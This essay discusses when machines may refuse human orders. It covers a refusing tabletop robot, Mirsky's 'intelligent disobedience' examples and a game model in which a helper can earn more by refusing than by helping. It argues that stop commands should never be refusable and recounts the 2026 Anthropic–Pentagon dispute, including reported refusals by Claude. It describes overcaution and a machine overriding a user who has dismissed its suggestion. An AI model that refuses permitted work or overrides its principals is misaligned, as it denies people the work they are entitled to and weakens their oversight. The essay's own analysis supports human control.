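The best-known case for refusal is the guide dog. If a blind handler says "forward" when a car is coming, a trained dog stays where it is. The dog has information that even a handler with excellent judgment lacks, the danger is immediate, and refusing leaves both of them safely on the curb.

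Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that could refuse in a similar way and explain itself. It accepts an order only if five conditions hold:

- It knows how to do what the person asks.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- The person's role obliges it to obey.
- The order doesn't violate a principle, such as avoiding harm.

They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot on a tabletop. A person told it to walk forward, but its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this, and when the person gave the order again, it walked forward.

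The refusal let the person supply a missing fact, after which the person's decision stood. A patrol boat could handle a questionable order the same way. If told to approach the pier, it might report a swimmer and wait until the operator replied that the swimmer had climbed out. But the tabletop robot could not check the promise, so a prankster could have walked it off the edge. Its safety principle also counted any action that might harm someone as unsafe, so a boat that applied it strictly would never leave the dock. Briggs and Scheutz presented the demonstration as a proof of concept and had written the robot's explanations by hand.

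A single order can be harmless even when the plan behind it is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot should propose another route before they reach the crossing. Mirsky uses a five-step model for such decisions. The same model could guide an autonomous boat in a harbor that has a standing goal of protecting people and is ordered to go to the fuel dock. The boat infers that the operator expects it to go straight there, and checks that plan against its goals. If the plan crosses a swimming race, the boat proposes a detour or asks for clarification, and overrides the order only if it must.

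Some of Mirsky's examples go further than the guide dog does. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But that user has seen the suggestion and may know better, perhaps because the odd wording is quoted from a statute. A machine has a much weaker case for refusing once the person has its information and repeats the order, unless somebody else would bear the risk. An operator can accept the chance of scratching the authority's boat, but can't accept a risk of injury on a swimmer's behalf.

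Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, modeled the guide dog's situation mathematically. A leader proposes an action, and a helper who can recognize harmful actions either obeys or blocks it. The helper scores a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if a safe route to the leader's goal exists, the two will reach the goal under optimal play, even though the helper gets no reward for reaching it.

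They also found what they call safety traps, situations with no safe way to the goal, in which the leader keeps proposing harmful actions and the helper keeps earning points for refusing them. For example, a patrol boat scored this way would earn the most points if its operator repeatedly ordered it onto the rocks and it refused each time. A designer who wants a helpful machine therefore has to choose its rewards carefully, or it may earn more by refusing than by doing its job.

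The game assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the helper is always right about harm, but Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice. Refusing to move is safe for a dog on a curb, but not for a dog halfway across the road or a boat in the ferry channel.

### Why stopping is different

In Hornig and Mirsky's game, a refusal always leaves things as they are. But a machine that refuses an order to stop continues doing something that a person has tried to end. This is a good reason not to let a machine refuse stop commands, even if it is allowed to refuse others. The harbor boat usually loses a few minutes of its patrol if it obeys a mistaken stop, but it may hit a kayak if it refuses a justified one.

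A stop command is most useful when the machine's own judgment has failed. The uncrewed boat that capsized its towboat in California was following its rule to keep 80 meters from everything around it. If it had been free to decide whether to obey a stop command, it would have applied the same rule. The argument from accountability also implies that a person who has to answer for a machine needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the machine's own assessment.

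The dinghy example gives a rough idea of the exemption's effect. Suppose the boat is 99% sure and its operator errs 5% of the time. If the boat's confidence is justified, letting the operator decide lowers the expected value per dinghy by 0.4, from 9.8 to 9.4. If the boat is right only 60% of the time, letting the operator decide raises it by 3.5, from 2 to 5.5. The exemption is worthwhile if there is more than about a 10% chance that the boat is that overconfident. The threshold would be lower if a wrong tow could kill someone.

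A machine that obeys every stop command would obey the toddler in the car, unless the designer limits who can give the command. The car could accept stop commands only from a parent or a remote operator, and it would not have to judge whether a particular command was wise. Some risk would remain, since a thief who stole the harbor console could stop the guard boat. The authority would have to protect the console and notice when the boat stops.

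If a sudden stop would be dangerous, as for a humanoid robot or a boat in the ferry channel, the machine can help decide how it stops, within a fixed time, but it cannot refuse to stop.

This rule allows the harbor boat to take up to eight seconds to finish a collision-avoidance turn before obeying a stop command, because the authority chose that delay in advance. Designers of systems that take control from pilots similarly decide beforehand when the systems may do so. The rule would not allow the boat to decide each night which stop commands to obey.

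Mirsky proposes a related safeguard, that human designers should keep "ultimate control" over an AI's actions. In Mirsky's example, the developers of a surgical robot set the thresholds at which it may act by itself in an emergency. Because the developers exercise this control at the design stage, it doesn't guarantee that the surgeon in the room can stop the robot. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey by tricking it into overriding its safeguards, and suggests a second layer of protection. That layer could include a stop command that the machine can't refuse.

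### Whose command counts

A rule about obedience must specify whom the machine should obey. Briggs and Scheutz defined two ranks of people who could command their robot. A supervisor could give it ordinary orders, but only an administrator could give certain reserved ones. This works if everyone belongs to one hierarchy. The harbor boat has an operator who uses it, an authority that owns it, a company that wrote its software, and a coast guard that can close the harbor, and no single chain of command connects them.

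Suppose the builder programmed the boat to stay out of a restricted anchorage, and the operator orders it in. By refusing, the boat carries out the builder's earlier instruction. Mirsky considers the objection that a machine can't truly disobey if its developers programmed it to, and replies that the refusal is still disobedience toward the user. The boat is in fact obeying the builder and disobeying the operator at the same time. Many refusals by machines are likewise disagreements between people, one of whom gave instructions months earlier through the software.

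The US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a disagreement of this kind in 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using a version called Claude Gov under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which restricted the use of its products in defense work.

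Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes military decisions but argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. That argument resembles the guide dog's case, because a developer may know about weaknesses in a model that its user has not seen. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rested partly on the same kind of knowledge, since it warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, which is a judgment about law and rights on which a developer has no special information.

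The dispute also concerned how much influence Anthropic had over a model already in military use. The California court found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. The two restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could change the model only by supplying a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test first. In August, the court ruled that one of the designations was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

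In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which a model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. In one, the ordinary commercial model had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

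The majority did not require a finding that Anthropic meant harm. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the decision allows the government to treat a supplier's restrictions on use as a risk in themselves. A commander has reason to worry about such restrictions, because a refusal that a developer trained into a model may first appear during an operation. But almost every AI developer trains its models and could supply new versions, so this reasoning could apply to nearly any supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

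The appeals ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favored the executive branch (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

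The courts interpreted procurement laws and the Constitution's protections for speech and fair procedure. Neither decided who should have final authority over an AI system. The California court noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier. Choosing another supplier is the simplest remedy for a buyer who dislikes a developer's limits, and it works best before the buyer depends on the product.

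A harbor authority could avoid a similar dispute by listing in its contract every kind of order the boat will refuse, who set each limit, and who can lift it. The authority could then test the boat against the list.

The contract should also specify how long it takes to lift a limit. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in one negotiating meeting that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. A phone call might be acceptable for a surveillance program planned over several weeks, but if a swimmer is drowning in the restricted anchorage, the harbor operator can't wait for the builder to answer.
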